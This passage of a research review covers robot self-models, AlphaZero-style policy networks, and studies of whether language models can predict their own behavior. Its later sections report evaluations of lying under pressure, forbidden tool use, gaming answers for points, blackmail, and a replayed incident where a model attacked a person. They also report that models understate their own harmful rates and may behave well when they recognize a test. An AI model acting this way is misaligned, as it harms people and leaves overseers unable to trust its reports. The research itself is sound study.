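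The researchers compared this robot with two versions that made only random movements, running 30 trials of each. The robot found the right arrangement of limbs in 13 trials, compared with 7 and 8 for the other versions. That difference could be due to chance, but the robot's final self-model had a clearly smaller average error, at 7.3 cm compared with 9.6 and 9.7 cm.

The lower part of one leg then broke off. The program restarted from its best self-model, keeping the arrangement of limbs and changing only their sizes. Its estimate of the damaged leg's length was wrong by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 cm for the versions that moved at random. The program used the new self-model to plan a different gait, and the robot moved forward again.

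The robot failed to identify its own structure in more than half of the trials, and even the best self-model predicted walking distances imperfectly. But that model was good enough for choosing a gait. Relying on simulation also reduced wear on the robot, because each trial used about 260,000 simulations and only 16 real movements. The candidate self-models tended to differ more from one another when they were less accurate (a rank correlation of .43), which gave the program a rough estimate of their accuracy.

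### Body models since then

Early self-models typically predicted only one thing, such as how far the robot would tilt. Researchers then turned to models of the whole body that could serve many tasks, according to *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025). One robot from Lipson's later laboratory learned a self-model accurate to about 1% of its workspace, according to Columbia Engineering. In *Teaching robots to build simulations of themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) had robots learn from watching their own movements, then use what they learned to plan, detect abnormalities and recover from damage. The method needed clean silhouettes against a white background, so *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) added steps to remove noise and pick out the robot in cluttered scenes.

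Robots in the newest damage tests adapt much faster than those in the 2006 tests. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2026) describes a soft robotic wrist built from six flexible plastic actuators. A camera inside the wrist records how it bends, and a self-model uses the bending to estimate the forces on the wrist. A cut or a burn makes these estimates wrong.

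The researchers listed 54 ways of damaging an actuator and assumed that an actuator damaged in more than three of these ways would stop working. That leaves 26,290 possible conditions for each actuator. Their program uses only 30 representative conditions and finds the weighted mixture of them that best fits recent data. For the whole wrist, this took 60 seconds of data and 4.5 seconds of computing. In tests of single actuators with one cut, updating the self-model reduced the squared error of the force estimates by 87% on average.

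The wrist then had to guide a robot arm along a curved surface by touch. Before any damage, it stayed in contact for 85% of the path. After the researchers burned one actuator and cut another, it lost contact and failed before the end. With an updated self-model, it again stayed in contact for 85% of the path, averaged over three trials. The updating process is not fully independent, because the program needs a force sensor or a known weight to provide the correct values.

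*Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) explains why such outside checks matter. It compared two self-models of a simulated arm that differed only in where they placed the joint axes. Both produced similarly accurate pictures of the arm, but the first misjudged the hand's position by 34 mm on average and the second by 2.5 mm. When a program used each model to find joint angles that would reach a target, both models predicted a miss of about 0.03 mm. The actual misses averaged 7.6 mm with the first model and 2.3 mm with the second, so the first underestimated its error by a factor of about 250. A self-model can fit all the data it learned from and still give wrong answers to a new kind of question, as with the smoker who predicted three cigarettes a day for the wrong reasons.

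Chen and Tan therefore measured the hand's position from outside to locate the axes. On a real arm with six joints, the median error in predicting the hand's position was 11.7 mm for the arm's standard model, even after calibration, and 6.4 mm for the self-model learned this way. But for the 12 targets that the arm could reach with either model, it missed by a median of 6.0 mm with the learned self-model and 4.8 mm with the standard one.

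### Planning with a quick guess at one's own moves

A game-playing program needs a policy model because the value of a move depends on what the program will do afterwards. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go with a neural network that takes a position as input and immediately gives two outputs. The policy output assigns each possible move a probability, and the value output estimates who will win.

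AlphaZero doesn't just play the move with the highest probability. It searches by trying out hundreds of lines of play, and at each position it follows the move *a* with the highest score:

score(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + *k* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the average result so far of the lines that used move *a*, *P*(*a*) is the network's probability for that move, *N* is the number of lines tried from the position, *n*(*a*) is how many of them used the move, and *k* is a constant. If *k* is 1 and the search has tried 100 lines, an untried move with a probability of 50% gets a bonus of 5, and an untried move with a probability of 1% gets 0.1. If 24 of those lines had used the 50% move, its bonus would be only 0.2, and the results would count for more than the network's probability.

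After the game, the program retrains the network on the search results. If 480 of 800 lines began with one move, 240 with another and 80 with a third, training shifts the network's probabilities towards 60%, 30% and 10%. The policy output therefore becomes a fast prediction of what the whole program would choose after a long search. The next search starts from better guesses and produces better results for training.

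The policy network is therefore a heuristic, non-self-referential self-model. It predicts the outcome of a search without running one, so the program can consult it without starting an endless loop. But the network is not specific to the self, because the program also uses it to suggest the opponent's replies. This is reasonable when the opponent is a copy of the program, as in training, but less reasonable when the opponent has a different style.

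A simplified self-model reduces the number of plans a robot has to evaluate, but its predictions can be wrong. Suppose a robot has five decisions to make in a row, with three options each time, which gives 3⁵ = 243 complete plans. If it plans as Self-AIXI does, comparing only the three options for the first step and leaving the other four steps to its policy network, it evaluates only three plans. But if the network predicts each later step correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. The robot can also compare all the options for more steps and leave fewer to the network.

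| Steps compared in full | Plans to evaluate | Chance that all the predicted steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 66% |
| 2 | 9 | 73% |
| 3 | 27 | 81% |
| 4 | 81 | 90% |
| 5 | 243 | No steps to predict |

Each extra step triples the number of possible plans. With 20 steps there would be about 3.5 billion, so the robot would have to rely on the network for most of them. To predict 19 steps correctly 66% of the time, the network would need to be right about each step 97.8% of the time.

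These percentages make the robot's decision look less reliable than it is, because many wrong predictions don't change which first step looks best. The robot also reconsiders after each step, so it never has to carry out the predicted plan. Whether the errors favor one option over another matters more than how many there are.

### Agents that act as if they will play badly

A policy model can be biased because it learned from someone else. Developers often build an agent by training a model to predict what people do, then having it take the actions it predicts a successful person would take. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, showed that such agents can be too cautious, acting as if a less competent player will make their later moves.

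Their main example is a card game with three rounds, in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Playing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best strategy. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next, and every other sequence loses.

Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they usually spoil the sequence later. Those who start with a heart win half the time. Only a third of the winners therefore started with a diamond, so an agent that imitates winners starts with a diamond a third of the time. The agent usually avoids starting with a diamond because other players often spoil the sequence, even though it never would, since every winner who started with a diamond went on to play two more.

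Retraining the model on its own games helps. In those games, a diamond at the start always leads to a win, so it no longer indicates a careless player. A larger model or more games by the same random players would not help, because the model already predicts those players perfectly. The next table shows several rounds of retraining, in which each new agent imitates the winning games of the previous one.

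| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 37.5% |
| Agent that learned from them | 33% | 67% |
| After one retraining | 50% | 75% |
| After two | 67% | 83% |
| After three | 80% | 90% |
| After four | 89% | 94% |

The odds of starting with a diamond double at each retraining. Douglas and colleagues proved that this process leads to the best policy in any game of limited length with a finite number of situations and actions, if the agent begins with some chance of taking every action. They point out that search-based training such as AlphaZero's can be seen as a solution to the same problem, since it too replaces a record of other players with the program's own choices.

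Their experiment with tic-tac-toe only partly supports the proof. A small network learned from all 255,168 possible games and was then retrained twice on games it had played against a random opponent. With a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5, its average score when it moved first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then 0.83. The researchers also measured how far the network's choices when aiming to win differed from its ordinary predictions. This gap should eventually shrink to zero, but it fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. The rise doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only the long run, but it means the network played better without steadily getting better at predicting its own play.

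The opposite happened in another experiment, where the network had to open a padlock with 15 switches after learning from experts who knew the code. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five changed. The experts always got those five right, so the network learned to predict success after setting them, even when it had only guessed. Douglas and colleagues then retrained it on its own attempts, including the failures. This reduced a measure of its false confidence from 1.39 to 0.18 but hardly changed its success rate, which went from 16.3% to 17.1%.

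Most people expected too much of themselves in charity, voting and household projects, and the cautious card player made the opposite error. Its mistake is closer to that of someone who predicts they will do what a typical person does, when they would do better than that. Both machines needed a record of their own past actions, which those people had but seldom used well.

### Networks that become easier to predict

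Training a machine to predict itself can also change the machine. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave networks a second task alongside their main one of sorting handwritten digits, small photographs or film reviews. They had to predict the activity of some of their own internal units. Training reduced a weighted sum of two errors:

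total error = *w*₁ × sorting error + *w*₂ × average of (*â* − *a*)²

Here *a* is a unit's actual activity and *â* is the network's prediction of it. Training can reduce the second error by changing either *a* or *â*. For example, if a unit's activity is always 0 or 10 and the network always predicts 5, the squared error is 25. If training narrows the activity to 4 or 6, the same prediction has a squared error of 1, although the network is no better at predicting which value will occur.

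The networks became simpler when they were also trained to predict themselves. Premakumar and colleagues removed the self-prediction outputs before measuring complexity, so they compared networks of the same structure. The connection strengths in the final layer were less spread out, and by one estimate the networks effectively used fewer parameters. Both results held for all three sorting tasks, and giving self-prediction more weight usually strengthened them. Accuracy on the main task mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, though it rose a little for film reviews. When self-prediction had too much weight, the smallest networks failed to learn the digits at all.

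The study grew out of attention schema theory, which explains awareness as the brain's simplified model of its own attention. Its results don't depend on that theory, but they leave open whether the networks became simpler because they predicted themselves in particular. The study compared them only with networks that had no second task, so a different second task, or a direct penalty for large activity, might have simplified them as much. Another study, *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), tested whether networks that predict their own attention also get better at predicting other networks' attention.

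Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, later found no sign that training language models to predict themselves made information easier to extract from their internal activity. The models send each piece of text through a few of many specialized subnetworks, called experts. One model learned to identify which of 32 experts in a given layer had ranked highest for a given word. It was right about 70% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing and 19% for always giving the most common answer for that word and layer. But simple programs for extracting information from the model's internal activity did about equally well before and after this training. Geiping did not use the same measures of complexity as Premakumar and colleagues, so the models may have become simpler without this information becoming easier to extract.

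### When to refresh a self-model

A body model goes out of date when the body changes, and a repair can change the body as much as an injury can. Avtges and colleagues cut five actuators and glued them back together, which left their stiffness about 9% above or below its original value. If a robot returned to its old self-model after a repair like this, the model would therefore still be inaccurate.

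The simplest policy is to refresh the self-model on a schedule, which is worthwhile if it saves more time than it takes. If an outdated model wastes 5% of a robot's working time, a one-minute refresh makes up for the lost minute after 20 minutes of work. The four-legged robot could instead start modeling again when its sensors gave unexpected readings, which saves effort but misses errors that the sensors can't detect. A person can also tell the machine about the damage. *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026) describes a model that predicts a robot's motion from its recent movements, its commands and a written description of the damage.

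A program's model of its own policy is harder to update than a robot's model of its body, because the update can change the policy itself. Correcting a robot's estimate of its leg length doesn't change the leg, but a planning program that revises its expectations about its later moves may choose differently now. Its self-model then has to be updated again to reflect those changes. AlphaZero deals with this by alternating search and retraining throughout its development.

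Geiping had the same problem on a smaller scale, because training a model to report its internal states also changes those states. If the correct answers came from a stored list, the model would soon be learning to describe an earlier version of itself, which it could do only by guessing from the text. Geiping therefore took each answer from the same run of the network that was being trained. Where a correct answer had changed during training, the model mostly gave the new one. But when tiny rounding differences decided between two experts, the model usually named one of the two without being able to tell which one the network had selected.

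### What to store and when to search further

A self-model has to leave out most of what happened to the machine. *Implementing Self Models Through Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (Jiang and Luo, 2024) proposes one way to choose what to keep. The design groups similar past situations and stores an average for each group. In a new situation, the program finds the closest average, then retrieves the individual cases behind it, including what it did and the resulting penalty. Recent cases count for more.

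Unlike the human summary with exceptions, this method also retrieves ordinary cases. A program forecasting whether it will be on time during a rail strike could count both its late and its punctual arrivals on strike days. Giving recent cases more weight helps it keep up with gradual changes, but works badly for rare events. If a case's weight halved every week, a strike ten weeks ago would count for about a thousandth as much as one today.

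Designers could avoid this by storing rare but serious exceptions at full weight. Suppose a delivery robot slips on a wet ramp once in 200 trips and loses ten minutes each time. Remembering the ramp would save an average of three seconds per trip, so it is worthwhile if checking the list of exceptions takes one second per trip but not if it takes five.

The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to run a fuller simulation. In the five-step problem, suppose the three possible first steps score 80, 60 and 55, and a wrong prediction of the later steps can change a score by at most 8 points. The top option can't fall below 72 and the second can't rise above 68, so further search wouldn't change the choice. If the scores were 80, 76 and 55, the robot could look one step further at only the top two options, evaluating six more plans.

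The robot does not need to correct every error in its self-model before it acts. If its policy network makes all three options look 20 points worse than they are, the level error is large, but the robot still chooses the right first step. The card-playing agent chose badly because it valued a heart correctly but a diamond at only a quarter of its true worth.

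## Tests of whether language models can predict their own behavior

Unlike a four-legged robot or a chess program, a language model can describe its own habits in words. It is a neural network trained first to continue human-written text and then to act as a helpful assistant. If a user asks whether it would give up a correct answer under pressure, it will reply fluently and can give the likelihood as a percentage.

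A model could give that reply by drawing only on its training text, which includes a great deal about AI assistants. Suppose all assistants give in to mistaken users on 40% of philosophy questions and 5% of arithmetic questions. A model that predicts it will give in more often on philosophy would rank the two subjects correctly, but its prediction would contain nothing specific to itself, since it would be equally true of other assistants.

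A language model has privileged access to its own behavior only if it predicts that behavior better than its peers do. Researchers can test this by asking a different model to predict the first one's behavior, and can control for generic knowledge by asking the first model the same question about AI assistants in general. Among people, peers' predictions ranked who was likely to vote about as accurately as people's own predictions did.

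### Predicting the next answer

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from *Looking Inward* (2024), by Binder, Chua and colleagues. They recorded a model's answers to many prompts, then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to predict some feature of the answer it would give to a described prompt, such as the second character. They also fine-tuned a second model on the same record of the first model's answers.

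Meta's Llama 3 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. Both had learned from the same record of Llama's answers, so Binder and colleagues argue that Llama's lead must come from something outside that record. They suggest self-simulation, in which the model may work out the start of its answer while processing the question and then report the feature it was asked about.

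In a further test, the researchers trained a model to behave differently without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions shifted towards the new behavior. If they had come from a stored description of the old behavior, they would have stayed the same.

Self-simulation would also explain some of the failures. A network produces each piece of text in one pass through its layers, and one pass can work out a word or a choice but probably not several paragraphs. When the models predicted some features of their own long answers, they did no better than guessing the most common value. They also had no advantage in predicting whether hints or a user's follow-up question would sway them. The training did not clearly improve their scores on a broader test of what models know about themselves and their circumstances.

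Llama's lead could also be due to GPT-4o being a very different model. Suppose a model's statements about itself correlate at .20 with its own behavior and at .12 with an unrelated model's. If they also correlated at .20 with the behavior of a near-twin, the gap between .20 and .12 would not suggest self-knowledge. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, included this comparison in a test of 21 openly available models, some of which were near-twins that differed only in the random numbers at the start of their training.

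The researchers took pairs of sentences that differed in grammar and measured how much more probability each model assigned to one sentence than the other, which shows directly what the model would tend to write. They then asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether a sentence was acceptable. In a second experiment, they did the same for the next word of a text, using encyclopedia articles, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words.

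The models' stated preferences matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between stated preferences and probabilities never exceeded .25, even within a single model. Similar models matched each other's answers better than dissimilar ones, but being the same model gave no advantage once Song and colleagues controlled for similarity.

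This doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, because none of the 21 models had been trained to predict itself. Only one family, OLMo 2, included near-twins, and its models are fairly small. But the study points to a comparison missing from *Looking Inward*, between Llama and a near-twin trained on the same record of Llama's behavior.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a newer study with a positive result, also lacks this comparison. It tested models that had not been trained to predict themselves. In one task, the models were given a creative-writing prompt and had to name a particular word of their answer, such as the second, before writing the answer. They were right between 38% and 60% of the time. Across the study's tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = .021).

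Another task used 196 ethical dilemmas, each with two options, on which three other models had disagreed strongly. A model gave an immediate answer, predicted what it would conclude after reasoning step by step, and then did the reasoning. All three answers were probabilities for the two options. The researchers compared them using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree:

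divergence = Σ *p* × ln(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* is the probability of an option after reasoning and *q* is the earlier probability. If a model gives two options 70% and 30% after reasoning, an immediate answer of 90% and 10% has a divergence of about 0.154. A prediction of 75% and 25% has a divergence of about 0.006. GPT-5.2's predictions were on average much closer to its final answers than its immediate answers were.

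GPT-5.2 could therefore predict, to some extent, how reasoning would change its answer. But reasoning may change most models' answers in similar ways, and Naphade and colleagues did not ask for predictions of what AI models in general would conclude. They even told the model to focus on its "specific biases and tendencies as an AI model", which encourages it to use general knowledge about AI models.

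They also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, to use arbitrary labels as the first or second word of its answers to 500 prompts. The model could then name the labels when asked what its first or second word would be, although it had not been trained on such questions. The second-word result is better evidence, because a model that ignored the question and simply began its answer would also get the first word right.

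### Predicting rates of behavior

Developers can find out a model's next answer by running it, but they can test only a few of the situations it will meet. A model's forecast of how often it would lie or misuse a tool would therefore be more useful than a prediction of its next answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested such forecasts with the most thorough controls so far.

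The nine evaluations covered knowledge, demographic bias, giving in to mistaken users, picking wrong answers for extra points, using forbidden tools, lying under pressure, breaking an airline's rules, handing customers over to human staff, and harmful acts such as blackmail. Six of the twelve model entries were small or mid-size models. The other six were three leading models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning.

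Each evaluation measures the rate of a behavior under several conditions. For example, the test of giving in to users measures how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and each condition is an academic subject. The model predicts the rate for each condition, and *r* measures how accurately its predictions rank the conditions. The table gives averages over all the models and evaluations with enough reliable variation to predict.

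| What the predictor saw | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | .04 | .16 | .10 (other models' reports about themselves) |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | .19 | – | .28 (an outside model given the same record) |
| The exact test items | .24 | .28 | .35 (other models' answers about themselves) |

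Predictions improved when the models had more information, but not when they were asked about themselves. With the exact items, the difference between .24 and .28 could easily be chance, and any advantage from asking a model about itself was probably no more than about .03. A model's own record also helped, but an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, predicted better from the same record. When the smaller models read one another's records, they predicted the rest of a record about equally well whether it was their own (.24) or another model's (.25).

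The .35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which removes some of the random error in each, so a fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. A single model's answers correlated at .27 with its own behavior and at .25 with other models' behavior.

Such a result would mean little if all the models behaved alike, since a model would then have nothing specific to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in behavior was specific to each model:

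specific share = 1 − (*r*<sub>pool</sub> / *c*)²

*r*<sub>pool</sub> is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If *r*<sub>pool</sub> is .6 and *c* is .9, the specific share is about 56%. The estimated share was about 4% for knowledge and about 97% for breaking the airline's rules. The knowledge share was low because the models found the same subjects hard. In the airline test, the models had much to know about themselves, but predicting their behavior was also hard because they saw only the start of a long conversation.

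The average behavior of the other models predicted a model's behavior at .53, more than twice as well as the model's own predictions from the exact items. That average uses real measurements, which the model doesn't have, so its weaker predictions don't prove that it lacks self-knowledge. But for forecasting an untested model, measurements of similar models may be more useful than the model's own predictions.

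### How the word "you" changes the answer

Models predicted different rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their predictions for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they had the exact items. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is desirable, their predictions for themselves were higher. Both differences made the models look better, as people's predictions about charity and voting did for them. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

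Models that predict better behavior from themselves than from AI agents in general can still be more accurate about themselves. Given only a description, models overestimated by 31 percentage points how often AI agents in general would pick a wrong answer to earn points, but underestimated their own rate by only 2. Across all the evaluations, however, they underestimated their own rates by 19 percentage points, while their predictions about AI agents in general were off by only 7.

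Part of the difference is in the kind of answer the models gave. Asked about "you", they often stated a policy, "I would not", and gave a rate of exactly 0%, much as people sometimes answer a question about their future by deciding what to do. Asked the same question about AI assistants, they estimated a frequency. In a separate experiment on wording, 27% of the paired answers gave 0% for the self and a higher figure for AI assistants, while only 3% gave the reverse. The gap between the two answers did not indicate how the model's behavior differed from that of other models, so the "I would not" answers showed no detectable self-knowledge.

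The models might have known their real rates but been unwilling to state them. To test this, the researchers gave some models a list of behaviors and asked only how many they would perform. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive behavior gives its predicted rate without requiring an admission. These predictions had a correlation of .00 with behavior. Describing the measurement in more detail made some denials stronger. One version of Google's Gemini had predicted picking the overvalued answers 75% of the time on average, but this fell to 0% when the description specified that they were wrong answers chosen for points. These checks make simple reluctance a less likely explanation, but they can't rule out consistent misreporting.

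*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that in replays of a test, Claude Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful, but this was not a prediction of what it would do.

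### The small signal that remained

Blandfort and Pawar also tested whether a model's predictions helped forecast its behavior beyond what the average behavior of the other models already showed. They used a partial correlation, which measures the relation left between two things after removing what a third explains. For predictions made from a description, the partial correlation was .04, not detectably different from zero. For predictions made from the exact items, it was .12 (95% confidence interval .05 to .20), mainly due to results on demographic bias and giving in to users.

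This is the study's best evidence that models have information specific to themselves, but other models' average behavior does not capture everything a model could use to predict itself without self-knowledge. A model might notice that a question's wording would mislead many assistants, and so predict its own behavior better than that average does without knowing anything about itself.

Self-simulation may also affect a model's predictions without the model using it as self-knowledge. In preliminary data, models predicted how well another, named model would do on exam questions. Their predictions matched their own performance (.28) better than the named model's (.21). Reading a question seems to start the process of answering it, and the result affects the prediction regardless of which model it is about. However, in the same preliminary data, models also predicted their own exam performance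 better than that of other models, and this advantage almost disappeared in the final test data.

Larger models were not clearly better at predicting their own behavior. On the four evaluations suitable for the comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behavior was only .02 higher for the leading models than for the smaller ones. The interval for this difference ran from −.12 to .17, so a real improvement remains possible. With the exact items, the correlation was .36 for the leading models and .32 for the smaller ones, but the leading models did just as well when the question was about AI agents in general.

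Some of the leading models also could not be tested in that evaluation. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never blackmailed anyone or committed the other harmful acts, so there were no differences between conditions for them to predict. They may have behaved well because they recognized that they were being tested, but the study could not check this.

### Training a model on its own record

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for tracking its own tendencies, so Blandfort and Pawar tried training models to do this. They measured how four models answered yes-or-no questions about themselves, and fine-tuned each to predict how often it answered "yes" to groups of similar questions. They scored the predictions on how much more often a model claimed a behavior when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". If a model claimed a behavior 80% of the time when that took a "yes"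 and 55% of the time when it took a "no", the gap would be 25 percentage points.

| Model | Fit to own behavior before training (*r*) | Fit to new behavior after training (*r*) | Fit to old behavior after training (*r*) | Average change in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | .46 | .93 | .74 | 27 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | .76 | .95 | .94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | .76 | .85 | .95 | 12 points |
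| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −.17 | .72 | .71 | 4 points |

All four models learned to predict themselves better on kinds of questions left out of the training. But a language model uses the same network to predict its behavior and to produce it, so the training also changed how the models answered the questions. The training record would stay correct only if it described the model that the training produced.

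Blandfort and Pawar say the retrained Llama partly predicts its old behavior. Their figures support that claim better for Qwen, whose predictions fitted its old behavior more closely than its new behavior. Llama's behavior changed most, but its predictions fitted its new behavior better than its old behavior. Perhaps the training changed Llama's behavior and its predictions in the same direction.

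Training can also make a model more predictable in general. After the same training, Llama's self-reports about demographic bias improved by .22, but predictions of Llama's behavior based on the average behavior of other models also improved, by .13, so only the remaining .09 could reflect self-knowledge. No version of the training consistently improved self-prediction across the other evaluations.

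### Describing a state and detecting it

A model can describe itself accurately without introspecting. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a "transformer-based language model" because it learned to do so in training. This description is a stored self-model, like a patient's memory of their traits. Lindsey counts a description as introspective only if it depends on the internal state it describes, by a route other than the model reading its own output. The model must also represent the state to itself before putting it into words, and Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence that models do this.

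To test for this dependence, Lindsey recorded the network activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the network while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when the activity was added at the right strength and location. They reported it before they had written any text that could have revealed it. A stored description could not produce these answers, although the ability is unreliable and models do not normally run with injected activity.

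Geiping trained models to report their own naturally occurring states, an ability comparable to proprioception, the bodily sense of where one's limbs are. The reported state must be checkable from outside and not visible in the text, and the report must change when the state changes. The models learned to report which part of the network had processed a word and how uncertain they had been about the next word. They did not learn to report some other quantities, such as how much weight the leading expert had received.

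When Geiping forced a word through a different expert, the models still named the expert correctly more often than chance, except when the replacement was completely random, so their reports depended partly on the actual state. But learning to report these states hardly changed the models' honesty and only slightly improved their answers about hypothetical sentences. Knowing which expert handled a word is also very different from knowing whether one would lie.

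Models' reports on other internal settings have failed a simple control. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, asked four models to write a sentence and judge whether their temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a deliberately crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. As a control, other models judged the temperature from the same sentence. The models judged their own temperature no better than the other models did, and none did better than chance.

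Song, Lederman and colleagues propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation. This standard is hard to meet when a model predicts a single answer, because an outsider with access to the model can just ask the question and read the reply. It could be easier to meet when the model predicts how often it will give a particular answer, since an outsider would need many runs to measure that rate.

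### One answer or a rate across situations

Blandfort and Pawar gave four models the same kind of training that Binder and colleagues had used, with 30,000 examples of questions about single answers. They then tested whether the models had also become better at predicting how often they would behave in certain ways.

| Model | Correct about single answers, before and after | Self-reported rates (*r*), before and after |
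|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46%, 74% | .18, .19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34%, 70% | .13, .20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53%, 65% | .03, −.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62%, 71% | .02, .04 |

Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 38–43% of the time, so the models learned a lot about single answers but almost nothing about rates. This training had no second model as a control, so the gains alone don't prove privileged access.

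Blandfort and Pawar offer a possible explanation. When a model processes a prompt, the network's activity already contains the beginnings of its answer, and training only has to teach the model to report them. But how often a model behaves a certain way depends on how it would respond to many prompts, and no single pass through the network contains that rate. Training can therefore only teach the model particular facts, such as the rate for one family of questions. Similarly, a person can tell at once which of two dishes they would order, but not how often they have ordered fish.

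The distinction partly reconciles the findings, because Binder and colleagues tested single answers and Blandfort and Pawar mostly tested rates. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Song and colleagues also tested single items and found no self-advantage. And when Blandfort and Pawar gave models the exact test items, the models predicted their outcome on each item separately and the researchers averaged the predictions. The models therefore did not have to estimate a rate across situations, yet they did no better than when asked about AI agents in general.

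Practice may explain more of the difference, since Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not. But in the four models above, practice on single answers did not consistently improve predictions from the exact items. Correlations rose slightly for Llama and Qwen and fell for Gemma and DeepSeek. Many of those items were about behavior beyond the next word, such as whether the model would back down after a user objected. Binder and colleagues' models also had no advantage on that kind of question.

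On present evidence, privileged access is most plausible for immediate features of an answer that a model has practiced predicting. Even for these features, some of the apparent advantage may come from similarity between models. Researchers could measure how much by training nearly identical models on the same record and checking whether each still predicted itself best. Blandfort and Pawar suggest other tests, such as having a model write out its answer to an item before predicting its behavior. If this improved the prediction, the model could simulate itself but was not doing so unprompted.

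Researchers have suggested letting a model consult a log of its past behavior to report how often it does something. The model could then describe itself accurately without introspection, though in their experiments an outside model made better use of such a log than the model whose behavior was recorded.
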